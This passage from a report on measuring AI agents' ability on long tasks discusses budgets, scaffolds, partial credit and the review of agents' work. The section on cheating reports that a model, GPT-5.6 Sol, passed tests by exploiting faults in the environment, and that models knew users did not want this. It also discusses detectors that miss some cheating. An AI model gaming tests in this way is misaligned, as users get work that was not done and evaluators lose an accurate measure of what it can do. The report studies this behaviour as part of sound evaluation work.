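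This is the clearest evidence that history itself makes later steps harder, because neither the length of the history nor the position of the step can explain the difference. Its main limitation, as Peng and colleagues point out, is that an artificial task cannot show how large the effect is in open-ended work. An agent that has just seen its tests fail has feedback that a model reading a list of its own unmarked mistakes lacks.

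*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthens tasks while keeping the domain fixed, either by inserting steps that even a perfect agent could not skip, such as permission checks on a computer, or by combining several independent tasks into one. The study collected more than 3,100 runs in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and robot control. As tasks got longer, planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a growing share of the failures.

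The paper mentions an agent that can reliably move a coloured cube but fails completely when a task needs three steps in a row. It describes such declines as small errors compounding, but an agent that is 95% reliable at each step would still complete all three 86% of the time, so either the added steps were harder or combining them created a new difficulty. Lengthening a task within one domain removes many differences between short and long tasks, but the added steps can still be harder or easier than the original ones.

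The finding about planning and memory is also less certain than the decline in success. A language model read each run and assigned the causes of failure. Its agreement with a human on a trial set of 40 runs was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while two humans' agreement with each other was 0.61. One run can have several labels, and a label such as "forgetting" does not prove that the agent would have succeeded with a better memory.

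### When agents repair their mistakes

Multiplying the steps' success rates underestimates how well agents do when they notice and correct their errors. If a step goes right with probability p and the agent later corrects a failed step with probability r, the step's final success rate is p + (1 − p)r. An agent that gets each of four repairs right 80% of the time at first, and later corrects half of its mistakes, has a final success rate of 90% on each repair. It completes all four 66% of the time instead of the predicted 41%, which gives a residual of −0.47.

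Tests of separate stages can miss an agent's ability to correct its earlier mistakes because they stop at the end of the stage. In a full run, a test of the finished program may reveal a mistake the agent made hours earlier, while there is still time to correct it. Earlier work can also save the agent effort. Deng and colleagues found that, in the first half of a project, agents typically needed fewer turns per milestone when they worked continuously than when they did the same milestones separately, because they already knew the code. This advantage disappeared later as errors accumulated.

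In ChainSWE, GPT-5.5 with summarised conversations completed 25 chains when it kept its own changes and 23 when it worked from repaired states. Jin and colleagues suggest that correct earlier fixes left useful context. The result fits that explanation, but a difference of two chains could easily be due to chance.

Recovery may also explain why people's success falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. On twelve-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, a constant failure rate would have reduced their success rate to about 0.4%, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also noted that combining results from people of different abilities would produce a similar curve even if nobody corrected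 anything.

Wang and colleagues looked for missed chances to recover in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically occurred in the first fifth of a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the final failure, but no agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent's own state to a point before the fault would have been enough for recovery in 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

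These numbers show how agents fail to recover but not how often, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. That excluded any run in which an agent corrected its mistake and succeeded. A language model did the annotation, with high confidence in fewer than half of its records.

### Checkpoints from a reference solution

To test a later stage separately, evaluators need a state in which the earlier stages are complete, which they usually take from a reference solution. *EvoArena* (2026), for example, applies the reference update after every step of its software tasks, so no agent has to build on its own mistakes.

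An agent's correct work may differ from the reference solution. Suppose the first stage of a project is to create a database table of orders. The reference solution stores each customer's name in the table, while the agent would have stored a customer number and looked up the name elsewhere, which works too. If the second stage starts from the reference table, it tests how well the agent extends somebody else's design, which may be easier or harder than extending its own. Multiplying the two stages' success rates then combines results that could not come from the same run.

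A clean checkpoint can also give the agent information it would not have in a full run. The completed earlier stages may show which files matter or how the developers divided the work. This makes the prediction too high, so the residual can be positive even if accumulated history does no harm.

The same problem affects the evidence from ChainSWE. In one chain, the developers' fix changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named, and a later test failed. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to one shared file, such omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. They acknowledge that some later tests require changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier bug reports. In those cases, the agent fails because it did not anticipate the developers' choices, even if it fixed the reported bug properly.

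Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the residual with several reasonable sets of stages and checkpoints, and drawing a conclusion only if the residual's sign is the same for all of them. An evaluator could also start each stage from states the agent reached in its own successful work, which would fit its path much better. But collecting those states requires running the long task repeatedly, and an agent that rarely gets past the early stages would provide few of them.

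## Budgets, scaffolds and the cost of runs

A long run can fail because the agent lacks the ability, its budget was too small, or its scaffold failed to track the work. All three causes look the same in the results, so evaluators need budgets and scaffolds that help distinguish them.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR begins by connecting the model to its test software and learning how the model behaves. For an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface. For an open model, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and stores none of the data, because most of the tasks are private.

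METR then tries the model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. These tasks are separate from the test tasks because, if METR picked the scaffold that scored best on the test itself, it would sometimes pick one that had scored well by chance.

METR's main test has six runs per task, about 1,000 in all. The full set should finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart some runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs that may involve reward hacking, and several people review these and decide the final scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

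METR also checks whether the budget was large enough. It recalculates the time horizon as if every run had stopped at a lower token limit, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the horizon levels off well before the real limit, more tokens would probably not have helped. When METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per run, the model improved only modestly after the first 5 million. But the horizon also levels off when an agent submits wrong answers early, even if it would have found its mistakes had the scaffold told it to continue.

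### Rules for setting a budget

Agents need more tokens for longer tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, on each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens needed rise with the time a person takes, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures imply a steeper rise, so the relation is only approximate.

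Part of the growth comes from the model rereading the whole record of the run before each action, as it does in a simple scaffold. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 100 turns use about 5 million tokens and 200 turns use about 20 million.

Suppose an agent needs 3 million tokens per hour of human time. A ten-second lookup would take about 8,300 tokens, and a two-week rebuild would take 240 million. The table shows what different budgets would cover. Its clock times and monetary costs are based on average rates from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran 17 models on 46 long terminal tasks.

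| Budget for each task | Tokens allowed | Share of need, ten-second lookup | Share of need, two-week rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million tokens | 8 million | 960 times | 3% |
| 3 million tokens per hour of human time | 8,300 or 240 million | 100% | 100% |
| 90 minutes of clock time | about 10 million | 1,200 times | 4% |
| $10 with GPT-5.5 | 2 million | 240 times | 0.8% |
| $10 with MiniMax M3 | 33 million | 4,000 times | 14% |

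Giving every task the same budget of tokens, time or money favours short tasks. AISI nevertheless used a cap of 2.5 million tokens in its cyber tests. It accepts that the cap lowers success rates, but says that a cap keeps horizons measurable and comparable between models. When AISI counted successes up to 50 million tokens instead, the 80% horizon of the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend for models released over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

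METR's finding that extra tokens barely help seems to contradict this, but AISI's lower cap is only half the 5 million tokens at which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began to level off. AISI's agents also have more reason to continue. The cyber tests show the agent whether it has succeeded, so a wrong answer does not have to end the run (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

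A budget proportional to human time suits both the lookup and the rebuild in the table only because the example assumes that the budget an agent needs is exactly proportional to human time. If that need instead grows with human time to the power of 0.7, a budget that is right for a one-hour task gives the rebuild 3.7 times what it needs and the lookup only a sixth. The rule would then favour long tasks. It also requires reliable human times, which few long tasks have. In addition, an agent that can see its budget can guess how long the task should take.

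Giving agents equal budgets in dollars compares them by what a user would pay, but the price per token depends on how it is calculated. Li and colleagues' figures imply a price of $0.43 per million tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes an AISI estimate of $1.19 per 100 million tokens for the same model, or about $0.012 per million. Much of the difference is probably because Li and colleagues charged the full price each time the model reread its record, while many hosts discount text they have already processed. A $10 budget would buy 23 million tokens at the first rate and 840 million at the second.

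Larger budgets also leave evaluators with fewer runs. At Li and colleagues' rate for GPT-5.5, one attempt at the two-week rebuild would cost about $1,200, and six attempts at each of thirty such projects about $218,000. In its simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI averaged 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Even if an agent succeeded in all five runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

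### What a time limit does

Li and colleagues' tasks include repairing a broken data-analysis project and reproducing an experiment. Each run had a nominal limit of 90 minutes, and runs averaged 88.9 minutes, 239 turns and 9.8 million tokens. The average time was raised by Hy3, a model from Tencent, where several of the authors work. Hy3's runs averaged 176 minutes, while those of the other 16 models averaged about 83, so the limit cannot have applied to Hy3 in the same way.

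Li and colleagues classified 660 failed runs, of which 518 (79%) ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. The timed-out runs earned an average of only 10% to 35% of the available credit, depending on the model, so a few extra minutes would not have saved most of them. The scores are not enough to tell whether the agents would have finished in ten hours or never, but an evaluator could find out by saving the state of some runs at the time limit and letting them continue.

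Li and colleagues conclude that agents can often do individual steps correctly but have trouble finishing long tasks. The time limit alone could produce much of this pattern. They also tested the tasks on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 90-minute runs and adjusted the difficulty until the tasks were challenging, so the limit affected which tasks the benchmark contains.

Some models could act far more often than others in the same amount of time. GLM 5.1 averaged 120 turns in 93 minutes, while DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 321 in 84. A model may be slow because it thinks longer before each action or because its host is slow. A time limit makes sense if the user needs an answer in 90 minutes, but when the goal is to measure ability, it penalises models with slow hosts.

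### When more time changes the ranking

In 2024, RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, measured the progress of agents and human experts as they spent more time and money. Agents did better at low budgets and experts did better at high ones, so an evaluation that used only one budget could have favored either group. PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing machine-learning papers, found the same pattern.

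Newer models have raised the time budget at which people overtake agents. Claude Opus 4.6 usually matched the eight-hour human average on four RE-Bench tasks, so people would presumably need more than eight hours to outperform it on those tasks.

Newer models also make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance, and let them submit answers repeatedly. At these budgets, the newer models solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. Comparing models only at a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations. The extra tokens helped little on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running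 a program.

In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. One of the paper's scenarios would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it at AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million.

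### What scaffolds add on long tasks

On a long task, the record of the run eventually becomes too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. A scaffold can compress the record by having the model summarise the earlier turns and replacing them with the summary. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Compression also saves tokens because the model has less to reread, but the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out, unless it can recover that detail from its files.

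Some scaffolds let the agent keep notes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared one with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. On long tasks, the notes helped none of ten models and made six worse. Kimi K2.5 dropped the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing and rereading notes takes effort that may be unnecessary for a capable model, although a different note-keeping design might have worked better.

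Other scaffolds use several copies of a model. In Triframe, which METR built, one copy suggests a strategy, several propose the next action and several more rate the proposals. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared ReAct with two other designs, one that has a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that plans before acting. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by up to 28 percentage points. On those questions, the design with a rater beat ReAct for Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

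An evaluator can also split a budget between several separate attempts at the whole task. McFadyen and colleagues found that this helped most on exam-style questions and least on tasks where agents change files or programs. Repeated attempts give an agent more chances to answer a question correctly, but they don't help it rebuild a program if every attempt ends unfinished.

### METR's comparison of scaffolds

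METR (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, on long software tasks and found no statistically significant difference from two other scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

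Some of the failures suggest that these scaffolds work better with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering more help, although there was no user. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In an earlier test, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold, though the two sets of tasks were not identical.

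Other studies found larger differences. In *FromPitch2Board* (2026), where agents manage a simulated football club, the scaffolds Claude Code, Codex and Pi all beat a basic scaffold that kept no memory. They raised management scores by 0.18 to 0.48 on a standardised scale, while the two models tested differed by less than 0.1 in any scaffold. The scaffold can matter on short tasks too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four scaffolds on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, and GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models tested. However, each task was run only once per model and scaffold, so GPT-4o's best and worst results differ by just four tasks.

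METR's result is therefore good evidence that its scaffolds were not holding those two models back on its suite, but it does not show that scaffolds rarely matter. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the scaffold affected open models' costs more than their accuracy, but the systems tested solved 87% to 99% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

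A scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked across different scaffolds. Rank agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. Both estimates are uncertain, and the second could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58. The paper recommends testing each model in several scaffolds to compare models.

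No single scaffold is fair at every task length. A lookup needs almost none of the scaffolding that a two-week project requires, and GPT-2 cannot use a modern scaffold at all. Switching scaffolds partway along the scale would make the fitted curve combine results from two different agents. A reasonable compromise is to run every current model in the same simple loop and compress the record only when it gets long, so that short tasks are unaffected. Evaluators could then repeat the whole test with the scaffold that worked best for each model on the development tasks and report both results.

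### The expenditure horizon

An evaluator can compare people and agents at every level of spending instead of choosing one budget in advance. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the amount of money at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones.

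If a 1% improvement costs c dollars of human work and an agent achieves an improvement of A(x) per cent for x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

A(x) = x/c.

The two curves cross in this way only if the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches works quickly at first but soon runs out of apples it can reach, and sending it back does not help.

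METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records. Two leading contestants told METR that six of their records had taken about 142 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model's estimates for the whole contest, scaled up to match the contestants' figures, gave about 16 hours per 1%. METR valued the time at $150 an hour and rounded the cost of a 1% speedup to $2,500.

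Six models then made one long run each, starting from record 78, which took about 86 seconds. They had 32 graphics processors and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. When METR re-tested the solutions, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

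These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest human cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. No run cost as much as $14,400, so using that figure also means assuming that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more after $10,000.

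METR probably underestimated the time humans spent. One contestant reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours per record that METR counted for the six records. Including this time would lengthen the agents' horizons. However, the contest's maintainer would accept changes that account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, partly because some tricks worked only for the exact target. Counting only those changes would shorten the horizons.

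The test ran each model only once on one problem, so it cannot show how much the results vary by chance or whether they apply to other research. Some of the models may also have seen material from the contest in training. When METR started earlier runs from a 2024 record, it found signs that models remembered later improvements. It therefore moved the starting point to March 2026, but by then the code already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy gains for the agents.

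METR measured agents working alone, but researchers more often work with them, and a person with an agent might do better than either separately. The expenditure horizon also requires a problem with a continuous score and fairly steady returns to effort, so it cannot be calculated for a tool call that is either right or wrong, or for a two-week rebuild that earns credit only when every feature works.

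## Scoring work that takes hours or days

A pass-or-fail test is usually enough for a ten-minute bug fix, because a half-finished fix is worth little. On a longer project, such a test doesn't measure how much useful work the agent completed. Suppose two agents each have to clean the sales records of eight shops, combine them and build a sales forecast, for a total of ten stages. The first completes nine stages but builds a forecast that doesn't work, while the second fails to clean even one shop's records. A test that checks only the forecast fails both, although the first agent leaves far less work for someone else to finish.

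When full successes are rare, a test that scores only full successes can hardly distinguish between agents. For example, one agent might have a 50% chance of completing each of a task's ten independent stages, and another a 70% chance. They would complete five and seven stages on average, but all ten in only 0.1% and 2.8% of runs. With 20 runs each, there is a 55% chance that neither agent ever completes the task. Counting completed stages would usually show the difference within ten runs each.

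### Partial credit and its weights

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the set of 46 terminal tasks by Li and colleagues, gives credit for parts of a task. When a run ends, a program inspects the files, outputs and running services that the agent has left behind and scores each subtask from 0 to 1. The score for the whole task is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each r is the score on one subtask and each w is its weight. The weights are equal by default, with extra weight on the final goal where the designers think it necessary. Some subtasks are pass-or-fail, such as whether all of a program's tests succeed. Others have continuous scores, such as how closely the agent reproduced a published measurement. In games, the score can be the share of levels the agent won.

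Li and colleagues count a task as solved if R is at least 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that threshold, while 241 scored below 0.05 and the other 491 fell in between. With a pass mark of 1, ten of the 17 models would tie at zero. Partial credit can distinguish models that tie under a pass mark. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both solved no tasks at the 0.95 threshold, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and once reached 0.94, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10.

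Li and colleagues describe all 491 runs with partial scores as real partial progress, which is probably too generous, because a run can earn a little credit just for producing files in the right format. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, so a high partial score is much better evidence of ability than a low one.

The weights can decide which agent ranks higher. In the sales project, suppose agent A cleans the records of all eight shops and stops there. Agent B cleans only five shops' records, but it combines those and builds a working forecast from them. If every other stage has a weight of 1, their scores depend on the weight of the forecast as follows:

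| Weight of the forecast | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

A company that wants clean records to build on would prefer agent A, and one that needs a rough forecast tomorrow would prefer agent B. The evaluator has to choose between these preferences when dividing the task into stages and weighting them. For example, splitting the forecast into five stages of weight 1 has the same effect as giving it a weight of 5, provided agent B completes them all. Evaluators should therefore publish the scores for each stage and check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

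### Partial scores and success rates

Grok 4.5 had the highest average score on the benchmark, 0.51. It solved 28.3% of the tasks with a pass mark of 0.95 and 19.6% with a pass mark of 1. The same average is compatible with very different success rates. With a pass mark of 0.95, the success rate would be zero if every run stopped about halfway, and 54% (0.51/0.95) if every run either barely passed or scored nothing. Across the 17 models, average scores and pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the two measures put some models in a different order.

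An evaluator can't get a 50% time horizon by fitting METR's curve to partial scores, because the result would be the task length at which an agent earns half the credit on average, and the agent might never finish a task of that length. METR converts scores into successes and failures, which keeps the meaning of the horizon but loses information about the long tasks, where strong agents differ most. An evaluator could recover some of that information by also reporting the average partial score for each band of task length.

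Partial credit is also a poor guide to how much work remains. An agent that completes nine of ten equally weighted stages scores 0.9, but if the remaining stage, the forecast, takes a person as long as the other nine combined, half the work is left. Weighting each stage by the time it takes a person would correct this, but someone would first have to time the stages.

### Continuous scores and records of the process

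Some tasks have no natural end, because the aim is to improve something as far as possible. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 such tasks, including training models, speeding up software, solving puzzles and writing code for graphics processors. Each task began with a correct but deliberately poor solution. The agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve it, and a program scored the final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution.

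Each model attempted every task three times. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average score across the three attempts, but by only 0.122 in their best score. The weaker models could often find a good solution but did so less consistently.

Li, Yang and colleagues also measured how the agents worked. They calculated three scores from logged results and errors, without asking a person or a model for a judgement:

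- Solution framing is based on the best result the agent has reached in the early, middle and late parts of a run, so it rewards finding a good approach early.
- Execution is based on how often the agent's new versions run and give correct results, with deductions for failed builds.
- Feedback control is based on whether the agent keeps its best result until the end and recovers when a change makes the result worse.

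GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, and the same score for solution framing. GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 versus 0.889), and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at feedback control (0.920 versus 0.858). A developer who saw only the final scores would not know that the two models need different improvements.

These measures are useful for diagnosis but would work poorly as grades. LongCat-2.0 had the highest score for feedback control but only the sixth-highest final score. An agent that makes one small improvement and then stops has nothing to recover from, so it can score well on feedback control. Solution framing comes from the same results as the final score, so it can't independently explain that score. The average number of versions with a logged result ranged from 2.5 per run for one model to 16 for another, so some scores rest on few observations.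 All three measures also require a program that can score unfinished work, which many long projects don't have.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Even code that passes every automatic test may not be usable, because the tests cover only part of what people want from a program. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with full human review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple scaffold, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. METR then ran the tests the developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent had not seen, and reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand.

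The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, but METR judged none of the 15 reviewed solutions good enough to merge, or add to the project, without further work. The reviewers found these problems:

| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
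| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults in code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each solution that had passed, about a third of the time the developers had taken for the whole job. The agent had therefore done much of the work on these issues, although a strict reviewer would accept none of its solutions.

Even with zero successes in 15 attempts, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 18%. The reviewers worked at METR and did not maintain the two projects, which have high standards for documentation and tests. On LessWrong, an author from METR warned readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

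In a follow-up published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge 296 solutions that five models had written to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they would have merged only 68% of these. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for the human baseline. An agent with a raw rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

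The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the agents' pass rate on the tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass. Maintainers rejected some for poor style and others because they broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good work by agents as often as good work by people, an assumption the study could not test.

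Acceptance also seemed to improve more slowly than test results, by about 10 points a year, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. The study is therefore good evidence that tests overstate agents' ability, but weak evidence that they overstate how fast it is growing. Human contributors can usually revise their work after a review, but the agents could not. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

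The 2025 and 2026 studies provide little evidence on whether the gap between passing and acceptable solutions widens with the size of the job. In the 2025 study, the developers' own solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, and none of the four solutions that passed was acceptable. In the 2026 study, the developers' solutions averaged about 17 lines, and roughly half of the passing solutions were acceptable. But the maintainers in 2026 ignored missing tests, which were a fault in all four passing solutions in 2025. The studies also used different reviewers and mostly different models.

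Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect standard. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes proposed with the help of coding agents. Some went unmerged because they were incomplete or failed tests, but others went unmerged because of timing or workflow. Maintainers can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to make programs faster and found that only one fix in nine included a test of the program's speed. Most of the tests in the accepted fixes also passed on the old, slow code.

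### When the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a test without doing the work at all. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. The model's time horizon then depended mostly on how METR counted those runs:

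| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating and 67% if cheating counts as success.

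Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring whether users get the work they asked for. But it may underestimate the agent's ability, because it assumes the agent could not have done the task without cheating. Counting cheating as success assumes the agent could have done every such task without cheating.

Leaving out the runs where the agent cheated assumes that it is equally likely to cheat on tasks it could do and tasks it could not. If the agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, this removes many runs it would otherwise have failed and makes it look too capable. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which causes a similar bias in the opposite direction by making tasks look shorter. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving runs out also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

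METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap that would take about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time from the January update. METR trusts its suite only up to 16 hours, and the highest figure is far above that. The treatment of cheating also affects the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other figures would put it well ahead of Opus.

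METR instead relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

All three rules also depend on detecting the cheating, because a run that nobody catches counts as an ordinary success. METR's mix of automatic and manual screening may miss some of it. If 50 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the honest runs, people would have to read about 93 transcripts, roughly half of them from honest runs, and five cases of cheating would remain undetected. Those five would hardly matter among the short tasks but would matter a great deal among METR's few tasks of 16 hours or more.

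To measure a detector's errors, evaluators need transcripts in which people have already identified the cheating. METR released such a dataset, MALT, in October 2025. It includes cases in which models cheated without encouragement and cases in which researchers prompted them to cheat.

METR believes that the wording of a task and the scaffold's prompts affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may reduce the problem. But misunderstanding does not explain all cheating. In 2025 cases summarised on METR's research page, models showed that they knew users did not want such behaviour and disavowed it when asked. A better remedy is to fix the fault in the task and rerun the agent. If the fix makes the task harder, the evaluator also has to retest older models before comparing them.

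### Reviewers and model graders

Full review and the search for cheating both need people who can judge the work, and long tasks quickly use up their time. Six runs on each of thirty two-week projects would produce 180 results. If reviewing a result takes a tenth as long as doing the project, or 8 hours, the reviews would take 1,440 hours of expert time, more than half the time that all the human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' paper took. Evaluators can reuse the human times for every model, but each model's results need new reviews. Reviewers also disagree, as the 68% acceptance rate for human solutions suggests, so each result may need two reviewers.

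Agents can also produce work faster than people can review it. An agent that finished each project in 16 hours and ran day and night would deliver about ten a week. At eight hours per review, one full-time reviewer could check only five.

Evaluators can save time by running automatic tests on every run and having experts review a random sample of those that pass. If 60% of runs pass and experts accept 10 of the 20 they review, the estimated success rate is 30%. The small sample leaves a wide interval of roughly 16% to 44%. This method also assumes that experts would reject the runs that fail the tests. METR's maintainers checked failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

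A language model can do some of the reading. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a small pilot study, a model drafted each review by filling in a fixed form, and people then checked and corrected the draft. The form covered which required behaviours worked, which serious defects remained and whether the necessary tests were present. Answers to specific questions like these are easier to check than an overall impression, though a tired reviewer may still accept a plausible mistake.

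Other model graders work alone. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) includes one that compares a code change with a reference solution and rates it from 1 (does not address the problem) to 5 (works in the same way as the reference). For a short bug fix, the reference shows fairly well what a correct answer should do. But a two-week project has many good designs, and a grader may mark one down because it differs from the reference.

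There is little evidence on how well model graders agree with experts about work that takes days. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a model and a person agreed well on the causes of failure, but the comparison covered only 40 runs, and explaining a failure is different from judging a finished project. Li, Yang and colleagues used model judges to decide whether agents' solutions contained new methods, and only 3 of 252 qualified. Such judgements call for caution because models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update, according to Newsroom America.

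A model grader's high rate of agreement with experts can also be misleading when good work is rare. Suppose experts accept 10 of 100 projects. The grader accepts 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 the experts rejected. It agrees with the experts on 89 projects, yet more than half of the 17 projects it accepts are bad. A grader that rejected everything would agree with them on 90. Evaluators therefore need to report how often a model grader accepts bad work and how often it rejects good work, measured separately for short and long tasks.

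## Building tasks that take days or weeks

The strongest agents now fail too few of the existing long tasks for evaluators to measure the limits of their ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, counts 19 software tasks in METR's suite that are estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all but five of them at least some of the time. Measuring newer agents requires tasks that take people days or weeks, and designing each one is a substantial project.

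### What a long task needs

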